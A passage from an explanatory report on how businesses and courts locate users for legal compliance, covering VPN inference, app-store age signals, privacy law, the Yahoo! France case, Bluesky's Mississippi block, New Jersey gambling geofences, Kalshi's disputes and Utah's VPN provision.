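or about 2%. People in U are twice as likely as others to use a VPN, but there are so few of them that nearly all VPN users are elsewhere. If the site blocks every VPN user, it turns away about 50 outsiders for each person in U.

The third row adds the time zone, which matches U's for 90% of the people in U and 5% of the others. Of the 675 VPN users with a matching zone, 180 are in U, so the probability that one of them is in U rises to about 27%. If the site blocks only these visitors, it turns away fewer than three outsiders for each person in U it blocks, but it misses the 20 people in U whose devices show a different zone.

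This result depends heavily on the 5%. If U were Utah and many of the site's other visitors lived in Colorado or New Mexico, the share of outsiders with a matching zone might be 20%. Then 1,980 outsiders would match, and the probability would be only about 8%.

The calculation also assumes that VPN users set their time zones like everybody else. Someone using a VPN for work has no reason to change the zone, but someone trying to evade U's law may learn to. Adding clues makes this kind of assumption more dangerous. A visitor on Utah time usually also reads English and pays in dollars, so those two clues add almost nothing once the time zone is known. An agent that treated all three as independent would become far too confident.

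A new law can also lead more people to use VPNs. If a rule in U raised VPN use there from 20% to 60%, the chance that a VPN user is in U would rise to about 6% before the site looked at time zones. The example also assumes that the site recognises every VPN, which it can't. Finally, the numbers don't include the harm that each kind of mistake causes. A 27% chance might justify showing someone an extra notice but not refusing to serve her.

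### Learning that a rule applies without learning where someone is

Often a business needs to know only whether a particular rule applies, not where the user is. Someone else may be able to tell it, as Apple and Google now do in their app stores for laws that require apps to consider a user's age.

Google's *Request age signals* explains that an Android app can ask the Play Store which age-related features apply to the current user. If the reply is "mandatory sharing", the user is in a region whose law requires app stores to share age information. For all other users, the reply is empty. The app doesn't learn which region it is, and Google says it determines the location itself. According to Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)*, the signals became available for users in Brazil on 17 March 2026, and later for eligible Texas users who created their accounts after 28 May. In July, TechRepublic's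 *Google Plans Global Rollout of Privacy-Focused Age Signals API* (2026) reported that Google planned to extend them worldwide later in the year.

Apple's version gives the app a yes or no on whether age laws may apply, based on the person's region and account settings. A yes can be too little information. A developer posting as jarrodlombardo-eventbase, in *isEligibleForAgeFeatures and different legal requirements for different regions*, pointed out that Texas called for an age check at every app launch, while Utah, Louisiana and Arizona called for one at most once a year. An Apple engineer replied that a second function lists the features that apply. That list can be empty if a new law requires something Apple hasn't yet added, but the developer must still obey the law.

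It isn't always clear which connecting fact such a signal reflects. In *How can an app determine whether a user is in Texas*, another developer asked whether he could rely on Apple's answer instead of collecting location data. The person who replied, apparently not an Apple employee, said yes and guessed that Apple mainly uses the account's legal residence. If so, a Texan visiting Sacramento would still count as being in Texas, which is wrong for a law that depends on physical presence.

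Developers also complained in *DeclaredAgeRange API not triggering in regulated regions (Brazil, Utah)* that Apple's function wrongly returned "false" for a person in Texas with a Texas account, after the date Apple had said the change would take effect. Forum posts like these don't show how common the problem was. A more lasting limit, noted by PPC Land, is that Apple's signal covers apps but not the mobile web. It also provides only the information Apple designed it to provide, so the shop's agent couldn't use it to decide whether to ask for consent to a recording.

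Mobile carriers can answer a more general question, because they know which masts a phone is using. Some already sell a location-checking service through CAMARA, an industry project for shared carrier interfaces. A business submits a phone number and a circle on the map, and the carrier says whether the phone is inside the circle. This could in principle help with the recorded call, but the carrier must offer the service where the woman is, and privacy law may require her consent.

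Other methods would let the woman prove her region. In one, called attested location, secure hardware in her phone would sign a statement such as "this device is in California", and the agent would check the signature. Phones already use such signatures to show that an app is genuine, but using them to prove a legal region is still a proposal. A zero-knowledge proof would show mathematically that her coordinates lie inside California without disclosing them. Researchers have built prototypes, but ordinary websites don't use them.

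Neither method guarantees that the coordinates are true. A zero-knowledge proof works just as well on a position the user made up, so the phone must also attest that the position came from its own sensors. Even then, someone can feed the sensors false satellite signals.

Yes-or-no answers can also narrow down a person's location. If a business may ask about any area, each well-chosen question can halve the area where the person might be, and ten questions can reduce it to about a thousandth. A system that protects privacy would therefore have to limit the questions to real legal boundaries.

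### Friction and uneven errors

Questions drive some people away. Aylo alleges that one of its sites lost over 80% of its traffic from Louisiana when the state began to require age checks, and that its traffic from the United Kingdom fell by about 75% after a similar change. It estimates that checking everyone's age worldwide would cost it almost 80% of its revenue. These figures come from one litigant, and some of the missing visitors may only have switched on a VPN. They also concern people proving their age to a pornography site, and a furniture shop that asks customers which state they are in would surely lose far fewer.

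Asking can itself be regulated. Suppose the shop's agent emails the 10,000 people on its trade fair list to find out where they live. Canada's anti-spam law generally requires prior consent for commercial messages, and it counts a message asking for consent to send advertising as one. If the agent's email also asked for that consent, the agent could break the law before learning that it applied.

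Inferring a user's location avoids the friction of asking, but it is wrong more often for people from some countries than others. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often taking them for Americans or Britons. The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it tended to treat technical skill as Western and fluent English as American. An agent that relied on such a model could deny a software engineer in Lahore the protection of Pakistani law because she writes good English.

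Models make a similar error with photographs. In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert people of seven apparent racial groups into 329 pictures with known coordinates. Although the locations hadn't changed, the share of guesses within 2,500 km of the true place fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model, when the person's apparent race didn't match the region. The editing also changed the backgrounds slightly, but tests with masked images suggested that this didn't fully explain the drop. The models focused mainly on landmarks when there were any, and more on faces when there were none.

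An agent is therefore most likely to get the location of travellers and migrants wrong. Judge Barlow's example works for most people with Hindi browsers, but a student from Mumbai who has just arrived in Salt Lake City may still have her laptop set to Hindi and rupees. If the website places her in India, it won't apply Utah's rule to her. It may also place a Utahn visiting Mumbai in Utah and make him pass an age check that no longer applies to him.

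### Conflict with privacy law

Privacy law restricts device positioning, the most accurate automatic clue, more than most other clues. California classifies precise geolocation as sensitive personal information and gives consumers a right to limit its use. Aylo adds that Virginia and Texas require consent to process it, and that Maryland allows a business to collect sensitive data only when "strictly necessary" for a product or service the consumer requested. Aylo doubts that Maryland's regulators would consider it strictly necessary to check the location of a visitor in Baltimore just because Utah wants sites to identify visitors in Utah.

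Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), location data about an identifiable person is personal data even if it names only a city. A business needs one of six legal grounds to process it, and the principle of data minimisation limits the business to the data necessary for its purpose. One ground is a legal obligation, but only obligations under EU or member state law count. A shop that asks a customer in Munich for her location because of a Californian statute would need another ground. It would probably claim a legitimate interest in obeying the statute, and would have to show that her interests don't outweigh its own.

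Still, the conflict is usually easier to avoid than Aylo suggests. Minimisation depends on the purpose, and an agent needs only the name of a state to find out which state's recording law applies. A state's name is much too coarse to count as precise geolocation in California. The conflict is sharpest when a law requires certainty, because a business may then feel it needs coordinates to catch people who give a false answer.

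Keeping evidence is harder, because the shop may want to prove years later that it had asked, but the GDPR limits how long a business may keep personal data. A short note that the woman said on 3 March that she was in California would usually be enough, and would reveal much less than a log of her phone's movements. However, sellers that rely on the exemption for out-of-state conduct in California's privacy act have to keep location records.

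These rules still apply if an agent guesses where someone lives from her messages instead of asking her. The guess is itself personal data, even if it is wrong. If the agent bases the guess on her face or on phrases typical of an ethnic group, the GDPR's stricter rules on data revealing ethnic origin may apply.

To locate the brother in Munich, the agent would have to investigate someone who has never dealt with the shop. Searching for his social media accounts would give it much more information about him than the recording contained. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a business that doesn't need to know who someone is doesn't have to collect more data to identify him just to comply with the regulation. The article concerns identity, not location, but the same reasoning counts against searching online for his address.

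## How well has geofencing worked?

Geofencing means allowing, blocking or changing a service according to the user's estimated location. Refusing access altogether is usually called geo-blocking. Courts have argued about whether geofencing works since at least 2000, when a judge in Paris asked three engineers how many French visitors Yahoo! could recognise.

### The Yahoo! case

Yahoo! ran an auction site from California on which some users sold Nazi memorabilia. Displaying such objects in France breaches the French penal code. Two French associations, the anti-racist group LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued the company. In May 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo! to make those auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo! replied that no technology could fully do that, so the court appointed a panel of experts: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, who had helped design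 the internet's basic protocols.

The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the experts' figures. The French association of internet providers told the experts that 20.57% of connections used addresses that did not look French, so about 79% did. The association's members served 87% of the people who went online from home. Multiplying the two shares gives 69%, and the experts estimated that a website could correctly identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses. Most of the exceptions came from multinational providers. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. Others came from company networks and services that hide a user's address.

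Laurie and Wallon proposed that Yahoo! ask visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, and store the answer in a cookie so that nobody had to answer twice. They estimated that checking addresses and asking for nationality would together identify nearly 90% of French users. Raising the share from 70% to 90% would require two thirds of the French users with ambiguous addresses to answer truthfully, and the order contains no evidence that they would.

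Cerf disagreed with this part, arguing that users could lie, that many considered such questions an invasion of privacy, and that a French court order was a poor reason to question people all over the world. Under his colleagues' plan, most visitors would not have had to answer, but an AOL customer in Ohio presumably would have. The panel did not estimate how many people outside France the filter would wrongly block.

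The court sided with Laurie and Wallon, partly because Yahoo! was already showing French-language advertisements to visitors in France. It also told Yahoo! to check delivery addresses, which would reveal a sale to France even if the buyer had hidden their location. Yahoo! had three months to comply before facing a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. The judge added that Yahoo! already refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals, and that extending the ban to Nazi symbols would cost it very little. If Yahoo! had banned them worldwide, it would not have needed to locate anyone.

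The order also confused two connecting facts, nationality and location. The judge wrote that a declaration of nationality "in effect amounts to" a declaration of geographical origin. But an American in Paris would truthfully declare that he wasn't French, and the filter would let him through.

Yahoo! banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, so nobody measured whether the filter would have reached 90%. The case continued in the United States, where Yahoo! had asked a court to declare the French order unenforceable. According to a case archive kept by EFF, a digital rights group, a district court agreed in November 2001, but an appeals court reversed the decision in August 2004 because the lower court had no jurisdiction over the French associations.

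### Blocks that rely on an IP address

Adult websites now face a similar problem in many places. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 US states with active age-check laws in January 2026. Pornhub has often withdrawn from a state instead of checking ages there. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Reddit that had to consider these laws, cites a February 2026 headline reporting that Pornhub was blocked in 23 states and two countries.

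Other sites check ages only where the law requires it, and a visitor with a false location can often avoid the check. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites through two commercial VPN services, using locations without such a law. Only one site appeared to detect VPNs. Two others checked ages in all of the more than 20 jurisdictions tested, so a false location made no difference. The test shows that evasion is possible on nearly all of these sites, but it did not measure how many people do it.

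A site's own traffic figures can't show this either. Aylo's reported falls in traffic in Louisiana and the United Kingdom followed age checks, not withdrawals, but the same problem applies to both. If someone in Baton Rouge turns on a VPN, the site counts one fewer visitor in Louisiana and one more wherever the VPN's server seems to be. Recorded traffic in Louisiana falls just as it would if that person had stopped visiting. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need other data, such as searches for VPNs and rival sites, and would have to compare Louisiana with similar states that had no new law.

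Some visitors may go to other sites instead. The state laws generally cover commercial sites where more than about a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. *The Impact of AI Search* concludes that this threshold exempts Reddit. So someone Pornhub blocks can find similar material on Reddit without hiding their location.

A government could try to close the gap by banning VPNs, or a site could refuse all VPN traffic. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns against this because employees commonly use VPNs to reach their employers' systems. A site that refused all VPN traffic would also turn away many more people outside the regulated region than inside it, as in the earlier example.

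Even without VPNs, an address-based block can affect the wrong people. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi because a new state law would have required it to check every user's age there. Bluesky's *Our Response to Mississippi's Age Assurance Law* (2025) contrasts this with the United Kingdom, where the company had to check ages only for specific content and features. According to Willison (2025), who quotes the announcement, Bluesky thought the law created huge obstacles for smaller providers and intended to keep the block until the courts had resolved challenges to the law.

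Some people outside Mississippi then lost access too, because their mobile carriers were routing their traffic through servers in the state, according to Dataconomy's *Bluesky blocks access in Mississippi over HB 1126 law* (2025). Bluesky's chief technology officer, Paul Frazee, said within a day or so that the company was working on an update to its location detection. The report doesn't give the number of people affected. This kind of mistake is likely whenever a service uses IP addresses to block a single state, because carriers route traffic from different states through shared gateways. The same routing can let in a person in Mississippi whose traffic goes through a gateway in Tennessee.

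The block also covered only Bluesky's own app. Other apps use the same protocol, and their operators could make their own decisions about Mississippi. A geofence around one app can therefore leave much the same posts available through another.

### AI developers' regional limits

Developers of AI models also restrict access by region, sometimes for national security reasons. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company said that three Chinese AI laboratories had nevertheless used Claude on a large scale through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused them of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid using it to copy Claude.

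Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic competes with them and supports export controls on advanced chips, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is serious. But the disclosure is also embarrassing, because it shows that Anthropic's own restriction failed many times.

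The figures cover only the campaigns that Anthropic discovered and chose to publish, so they can't show what share of attempts the restriction stops. The restriction may keep out most ordinary users in China and still fail against a well-funded company. Anthropic detected the campaigns largely from patterns across many accounts, including shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and would have had much less evidence from a single account with a plausible location.

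Anthropic's restriction also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Even a perfect location check can't enforce this rule, because a device in Singapore may belong to a Singaporean firm or to the subsidiary of a Chinese one. Sanctions screening has the same difficulty.

### Licensed gambling

New Jersey has allowed online casino games since November 2013, but people can play only while they are in the state. Each operator must therefore check players' locations continually, and a bet from outside the state can cost it money even if the player lied. Licensed gambling is the most demanding common use of geofencing, and operators combine several methods to make it work.

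The checks begin with the player's account. New Jersey's gaming rules require an operator's terms to forbid players to wager from outside the state or let anyone else use their accounts. Players must also consent to having their location monitored and recorded.

When a player logs in, software on her phone or computer checks the device and collects location data from several sources, which can include satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. In GeoComply's *NJ Officially Gets Online Gambling*, Anna Sainsbury, the geolocation company's chief executive, said a player might not get in because the system had not found enough sources of location data or because the device was running remote desktop software. So the software can refuse a player because evidence is missing, whereas a website with only a doubtful IP address often lets the visitor in.

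The next safeguard is a border buffer. Suppose a phone's measured position can be wrong by up to 200 metres. If the operator accepts everyone who appears to be in New Jersey, it will accept some people who are just across the border. If it moves its electronic fence 200 metres inside the border, everyone it accepts will be in the state, but it will also refuse many people who live between the fence and the border. Several suppliers set their fences back before the New Jersey launch, according to GeoComply's *Internet gambling off to good start in New Jersey*, but they did not disclose the distance.

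Players also move, so the software has to repeat the check. If the nearest border is *d* kilometres away and the player can travel at most *v* kilometres an hour, she can't cross it for at least *d/v* hours. Dorson (2025), in *Cost Of Geofencing Isn't In The Fence*, gives the example of a phone in Denver, about 90 minutes from the Wyoming border. Some systems would check it again after 75 minutes instead of every half hour. Others also account for the phone's speed.

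Early results in New Jersey were mixed. In late November 2013, Sainsbury said that about one in ten players in the state wrongly got a message that they were outside it. She added that this was "25 percent below" the level in Nevada, which had launched earlier that year. The Nevada figure was about 13% if she meant a relative difference, or about 35% if she meant percentage points. By January 2014, GeoComply was reporting a success rate of 95%.

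Those figures come from a company that sells the technology. The state's regulator, the Division of Gaming Enforcement, reported a better figure after the first year, a 98% success rate, according to GGB News' *New Jersey Reports on One Year of Online Gaming*. Many of the early rejections had involved players near a border. If the remaining 2% are login attempts, someone who logged in once a day would be wrongly refused about seven times a year. Payment was a bigger obstacle, since banks approved only 73% of Visa transactions and 44% of Mastercard ones.

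A 98% success rate at letting in people who are in New Jersey doesn't measure how many people outside the state got in. Regulators look for such cases. The Associated Press (2019) reported that New Jersey fined the technology company Gaming Innovation Group $25,000 after a flaw let a gambler in Nevada lose $29 on an Atlantic City casino's site.

There is also indirect evidence that geofences are hard to evade. Dorson describes New Yorkers who, before their own state legalised sports betting, crossed a bridge to bet from a car park in New Jersey. Nebraskans still drive to a cornfield in Iowa to bet during the football season. These bettors are obeying the law, which depends on where they are when they bet. If evading the geofence from home were easy, fewer of them would make the trip.

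The errors don't affect everyone equally. Someone who lives next to a border or a geofenced Native American reservation may have to travel several miles to place a legal bet. Sainsbury wrote in *The Economics of Accurate Geolocation Technology for iGaming* (2019) that regulators and operators would rather block a legitimate player than admit an illegitimate one. That preference is reasonable for casino games but would be much harder to defend for a service people need, such as online banking.

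Players probably accept the location checks because they want to gamble online and can't do so lawfully without them. They already have to prove their age and identity, so one more check changes little, and most location checks happen in the background. They also have a reason to keep their accounts in good standing, since they want the operator to pay out their winnings. People who object to constant tracking may never open an account, in which case the success rate doesn't include them.

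### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as $1 if a certain team wins. Several US states say sports contracts are unlicensed gambling. Kalshi, one of the largest prediction markets, says only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, may decide what it offers. The dispute is useful evidence about geofencing whichever side is right, because Kalshi has tried three methods in Nevada.

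Kalshi first decided whom to block using the addresses customers gave when they signed up. After a court banned its sports contracts in Nevada in March 2026, it blocked people with Nevada addresses, but visitors from other states could still trade, InGame reported. Kalshi later used the same method in Michigan. O'Boyle (2026), in *Michigan Ban On Kalshi Sports Contracts Extended*, points out that it can also wrongly block a Michigan resident who is travelling elsewhere. Both errors occur because the method checks where customers live, although the state is concerned with where they trade.

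In May the Nevada court ordered a geofence. Kalshi built its own, which according to the state used IP addresses. *Nevada Says Kalshi Geofence Doesn't Work* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports the state's complaint that the company had spent only $190,000 on it and had tested it with "family and friends". State investigators then bought banned contracts in Nevada without using a VPN. According to a petition quoted in DeFi Rate's *Nevada Gaming Regulators Escalate Kalshi Litigation With Contempt Request*, they made eight purchases on four days.

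Eight purchases prove that the geofence let some users through, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the number of attempts. The state also cited an estimate that IP blocking at state level succeeds between 55% and 80% of the time. The Paris experts' 70% falls within that range, but it was for identifying a visitor's country, which is easier than identifying a US state. Kalshi's earlier arguments hurt its case. While trying to show that an adequate geofence would cost too much, it had told the court that an IP-based one would not be good enough.

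In July Kalshi agreed to switch by 12 August to a commercial system that combines several sources of location data. KTNV (2026) reported that Kalshi would have to pay $120,000 a day or explain the delay under oath if it missed the deadline. The Nevada Independent's *Control Board* reports that regulators soon said investigators had again bought contracts from Nevada, this time on mobile phones. Chepkova's (2026) *Nevada Wants $120K a Day from Kalshi Over Geofence Failures* reports that Kalshi accused the testers of cheating. No court had imposed the fine by 17 August. The tests are weak evidence against the commercial system until a court decides how the investigators carried them out.

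### What geofencing costs

Kalshi had argued for months that it could not afford a proper geofence. The estimates vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| Amount | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Millions of dollars" | Kalshi, in a court filing of February 2026 | Technology to block Nevada |
| "Tens of millions" | Kalshi, in an earlier argument that O'Boyle reports | Geofencing in general |
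| $190,000 | The state of Nevada | Kalshi's own IP-based tool |
| $6.6 million a year | An unnamed geolocation expert, in Dorson | 5 million users, 11 checks each a month, one cent a check |
| $60 million a year | An unnamed industry source, in Dorson | 5 million users at $1 each a month |

Both annual estimates are probably too high for the number of users because they assume that every registered user trades every month. The higher one also uses the rate that sportsbooks and online casinos pay, and several of Dorson's sources thought a prediction market would pay less. The number of fences hardly affects the price because suppliers charge mainly for location checks. This weakens Kalshi's argument, made in an earlier case, that fencing off every Native American reservation would be too expensive.

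Nevada set its proposed fine of $120,000 a day at one fiftieth of Kalshi's estimated daily fees, which implies fees of about $6 million a day. On that estimate, even $60 million a year is ten days' fees. Kalshi's *Emergency Motion for Administrative Stay* (2026) also mentions costs that the industry estimates leave out, including lost customers and damage to its reputation. Those costs come from obeying the ban, so a cheaper geofence wouldn't reduce them.

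Kalshi also said it needed time. In Michigan, GeoComply's Chad Kornett testified that his company can usually install its system in one or two weeks and that most of the delay comes from the customer. Kalshi's lawyers replied that federal rules required extensive testing. Judge Rosemarie Aquilina gave Kalshi 30 days, with a fine of $500,000 for each day after that. OPB's *Kalshi ordered to sharply curtail operations in Washington state* (2026) reported that a King County judge in Washington state required a preliminary geofence by 19 August and a complete one by 2 September.

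More places followed in the autumn. On 16 September a federal appeals court held that a trade made on tribal land originates there, even if the exchange's computers are elsewhere, according to Canyon News' *California Tribal Gaming Dispute Raises New Questions About Kalshi's Sports Promotions*. A district judge then banned sports contracts on the lands of two Californian tribes. In November a Louisiana judge ordered Kalshi and other platforms to block everyone physically in the state for an initial ten days, according to Mckendry's *Louisiana judge temporarily blocks Kalshi, other prediction markets*.

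Kalshi withdrew from Utah the same month, after losing a case in federal court. Cabrera reports in *With no legal wins so far, Kalshi blocks operations in Utah* that the company first blocked users by the residence listed in their accounts and said a GPS-based tool would follow. Kalshi said it had more than 177,000 users in the state. Stated residence was a sensible stopgap because the company already had that information and could act on it immediately.

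Meanwhile, the federal regulator, the CFTC, told platforms to ensure nationwide access, as Keely (2026) reported on 5 November in *CFTC Directs Prediction Markets To Stop Geo-Blocking Users*. Platforms had 30 days to lift their blocks or explain why they couldn't, according to UA.News' *Senate Democrats urge CFTC to withdraw geoblocking demand*. A group of Democratic senators asked the commission to wait for the courts, several of which had ordered the blocks. Experts quoted in Keely's *CFTC Access Guidance Escalates Prediction Market Battle* (2026) thought the commission was mainly trying to strengthen its own authority. But a platform under both demands can't use more accurate location data to resolve the conflict, because even a perfect geofence that satisfied the state court would still defy the federal regulator.

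### What makes a geofence strong

The table compares the blocks for which there is evidence of errors in practice.

| Geofence | Main evidence of location | Who got through | Who was wrongly shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sites with local age checks | IP address | Testers with VPNs, on nearly all of 154 sites | No figure |
| Bluesky in Mississippi | IP address | No figure | Some mobile users in other states |
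| Anthropic in China | Not stated | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts | No figure |
| Kalshi's first block | Address given at sign-up | Visitors to the state | Residents who were travelling |
| Kalshi's own geofence in Nevada | IP address | State investigators, at least eight times | No figure |
| New Jersey gambling | Device positioning and software checks | At least one gambler, in Nevada | About 10% at launch, 2% after a year |

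Most operators don't know how many people they wrongly block. A visitor who gets an error message usually leaves, and the operator can't distinguish her from someone it meant to block. In New Jersey, the casinos and the state both lose revenue each time someone is wrongly blocked, so both have a reason to count these errors.

Requiring accounts helps because the operator can compare a person's location over time and close her account if she breaks the rules. But Kalshi and Anthropic both required accounts, and people still got around their location restrictions. An account records what the person claimed when she opened it, which may be false or irrelevant to the rule.

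Device positioning probably makes the largest difference, and it usually requires an installed app or the user's permission. IP addresses are less reliable. Kornett said in his Michigan testimony that they placed his house in four different locations, even without a VPN. An app can combine satellite, Wi-Fi and mast data and check for software that might falsify them, but a website that people visit once can't expect them to install anything.

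A player who expects winnings has a reason to tolerate location checks, and a casino that can withhold those winnings has some power over her. But a platform that earns a fee on every trade has a reason to check less strictly. Michigan's lawyer argued that Kalshi was delaying its geofence to profit from the World Cup, and put its trading volume over the previous 30 days at $30 billion. O'Boyle reported that Kalshi was earning more than $10 million a day in fees during the tournament. At that rate, a fine of $120,000 a day could be cheaper than blocking Michigan. To make blocking worthwhile, the fine has to exceed what the operator earns from users the geofence fails to block, which may be why Judge Aquilina raised it to $500,000.

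Regulators' tests counter that incentive. The friends and family a company chooses as testers can confirm that a block works on their own phones, but they may not look for its weak points. Nevada's investigators found failures that Kalshi had either missed or tolerated, and the Nevada Gaming Control Board (2026) could then ask a court for penalties. Adult sites and AI developers seldom face tests like these, so outsiders usually learn about their failures from researchers or the companies themselves.

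Licensed gambling has all of these features at once, so we can't tell from its record how much each contributes. Kalshi's experience in Nevada helps a little, because the company had accounts and real money at stake throughout, yet its geofence was weak when it relied on IP addresses and its own testing.

The furniture shop could afford location checks at a cent each, but few people would install an app and share their position to buy a lamp. The shop would probably have only an IP address, a delivery address and whatever customers tell it. The gambling method also assumes that a person is holding the device. If a gambler sent an AI agent to place her bets from a data centre in Virginia, the casino would have no phone to locate. If the agent controlled her own computer from there, the check for remote-access software might reject it.

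## What happens when the law accepts no excuse for not knowing a location?

New Jersey's casinos accept strict location checks because they want to take bets in the state. In 2026 Utah set a stricter standard for adult websites, and it applied even to companies that had already stopped showing adult material there.

Utah has required adult websites to check the ages of visitors from the state since 2023. The statute, as Aylo quotes it, requires a company that "knowingly and intentionally" publishes sexual material harmful to minors to use "reasonable age verification methods". Rather than check ages, Aylo had its free sites look up each visitor's IP address and block anyone who appeared to be in Utah. More recently, the sites have shown those visitors only non-explicit content. Soon after the law took effect, Google searches in Utah for how to get a VPN rose sharply, according to KUER's *Utah's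 online porn age verification law now includes VPNs* (2026).

On 19 March 2026 the governor signed the Utah Legislature's *Online Age Verification Amendments* (2026), known as SB 73. The act counts a person as visiting a site from Utah if she is "actually located in the state", even if a VPN or proxy server makes her appear to be elsewhere. Previously only private plaintiffs could sue, but under the act Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a site $2,500 for each violation and ask a court for further penalties. Anyone who intentionally disobeys a final order from the division commits a felony.

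Aylo sued on 22 April, two weeks before the location provision took effect. Utah agreed not to enforce the provision against Aylo for the time being. Cabrera (2026) reports in *Utah won't enforce new VPN rules for Pornhub's parent company* that the state extended that promise in late August on condition that Aylo kept blocking Utah addresses, and that it made no such promise to other sites.

On 24 September, Judge David Barlow granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends enforcement until the court decides the case. To get one, a challenger must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. The injunction covers only the location provision, and Utah began enforcing the rest of the act on 2 November, according to Biometric Update's *Utah separates adult site age checks from blocked VPN provision*. TechRadar's *Federal judge strikes down Utah's controversial VPN age verification rules*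 noted in September that the state could still appeal. The location provision was still blocked in early November. Its sponsor, Senator Calvin Musselman, told KSL, a Utah broadcaster, that lawmakers may have gone too far and that he might adjust it in the next legislative session.

### Aylo's argument and Utah's

A visitor to Pornhub with a New York IP address may be in New York, or she may be in Provo, Utah, using a VPN. If she is in Provo and Pornhub's owner, Aylo, doesn't check her age, Aylo risks a fine. Aylo could refuse everyone whose VPN it recognises, but it would still be liable for the people whose VPNs it missed. It therefore argued that it could remove the risk only by checking the age of every visitor worldwide.

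Aylo is a Cypriot company with no staff in the United States. It estimates from IP addresses that 86% of its visitors are in other countries, so a worldwide check would mostly affect people with no connection to Utah. It would also affect people in states such as New Hampshire, New Mexico and West Virginia, which considered age checks and decided against them. Aylo also said that no single system would work everywhere and that building several would take months or years. It estimates that it would lose almost 80% of its revenue. That estimate and its figures for lost traffic are a litigant's claims, but even a much smaller loss would be a high price for complying with one state's law.

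The provision could also apply to companies that had never withdrawn. The Free Speech Coalition's *New Utah Age-Verification Provisions Go Into Effect* points out that a site that checks the age of every visitor with a Utah IP address could still be liable if a Utahn's address came from a block associated with Arizona or Nevada. The coalition is the adult industry's trade group, but its point follows from how carriers share addresses. The problem can arise even when visitors aren't hiding their location.

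Utah's first argument is that if a site's duty depends on an IP address, a fifteen-year-old can remove the protection by installing an app. The site is also the only party that receives any information about her connection, so it is better placed than the state to notice that something is wrong. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's Department of Commerce, said the law was "putting the onus on the company to figure this out".

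The state also thought companies could do much more than they were doing. In Utah Public Radio's *Utah VPN law faces federal lawsuit from Pornhub's parent company*, Katie Hass, the director of the Division of Consumer Protection, pointed to online gambling and argued that companies were able to do more but unwilling. In court, the state's lawyers, who had proposed checking clues such as time zone, language and currency, said Utah wanted a reasonable effort, not perfection.

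The gambling comparison is weak for a free website, because casinos rely on accounts and installed software, and few visitors to Aylo's free sites have an account. The time zone argument is better. Aylo could question only VPN users whose devices were set to Utah's time zone, leaving nearly everyone in Europe and Asia alone. But it would miss some Utahns, and the state's lawyers couldn't cite anything in the statute that excused a site for missing them. When another legislator asked Musselman in February how a site could locate a VPN user, he replied, "I don't know the answer to that."

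### Why the word "reasonable" mattered

The older part of the statute requires only a "reasonable" method of checking ages. If a sixteen-year-old gets past a good check with her sister's driving licence, the site has probably still complied. The new sentence on location does not include that word. If the same girl gets past a good location check with a VPN, she is still "actually located" in Utah and the site hasn't checked her age. The act's summary also lists a safe harbour (protection from liability) for sites that use approved methods of checking ages, but nothing similar for location.

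Before the ruling, people read the provision in three ways, which match three of the levels of demand in the recorded call example.

| Reading | Who proposed it | When a site is liable for an unchecked visitor in Utah who appears to be in New York |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | EFF | If the site learned that she was in Utah |
| Reasonable inquiry | Utah's lawyers | If a reasonable effort would have revealed that she was in Utah |
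| Strict liability | Aylo | Always |

EFF (2026) thought sites would "likely" have to ask for proof of age only if they learned that a VPN user was in Utah. It was not confident, since it also called the provision a "liability trap" in the same article. The words "knowingly and intentionally" give EFF's reading some support, but they describe how a company publishes the material, and a company that puts a video online knows it is publishing it, whoever is watching.

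Judge Barlow agreed with Aylo that the amended statute "essentially imposes strict liability" for determining where users are. He wrote that Aylo would have to "geolocate its website users with perfection" to avoid liability, and neither side disputed that no technology can do this. KUER's *Federal judge blocks Utah's VPN update to its online porn age verification* (2026) reports that he would not rely on the attorney general's assurance about reasonable effort, because he had to analyse the text the legislature passed.

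The official in charge has promised to be lenient, but a later attorney general could take a stricter view. SB 73 also kept the private right to sue, and a parent seeking damages isn't bound by what the state's lawyers tell a judge.

The division was meanwhile drafting a rule on what sites would have to do. Aylo called the draft "fundamentally flawed" in a filing quoted in FOX 13 News' *Utah won't enforce VPN law pending judge's ruling in Pornhub lawsuit*. Other states have considered writing the standard into the statute. A 2025 Colorado bill would have required "extensive due diligence" beyond an IP lookup, according to Aylo's complaint, but it died in the state senate.

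A case in Indiana suggests that Utah's extra sentence mattered. Indiana's attorney general sued Aylo because people in the state could still reach its sites through a VPN. Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits* reports that his only evidence of access was an investigator in Indiana who had used a VPN server in Chicago. Judge Patrick Dietrick dismissed the case, partly because Indiana's statute contained no "actual-location rule or a duty to defeat VPN circumvention". He also relied on free speech and on limits to the court's jurisdiction.

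### The dormant Commerce Clause

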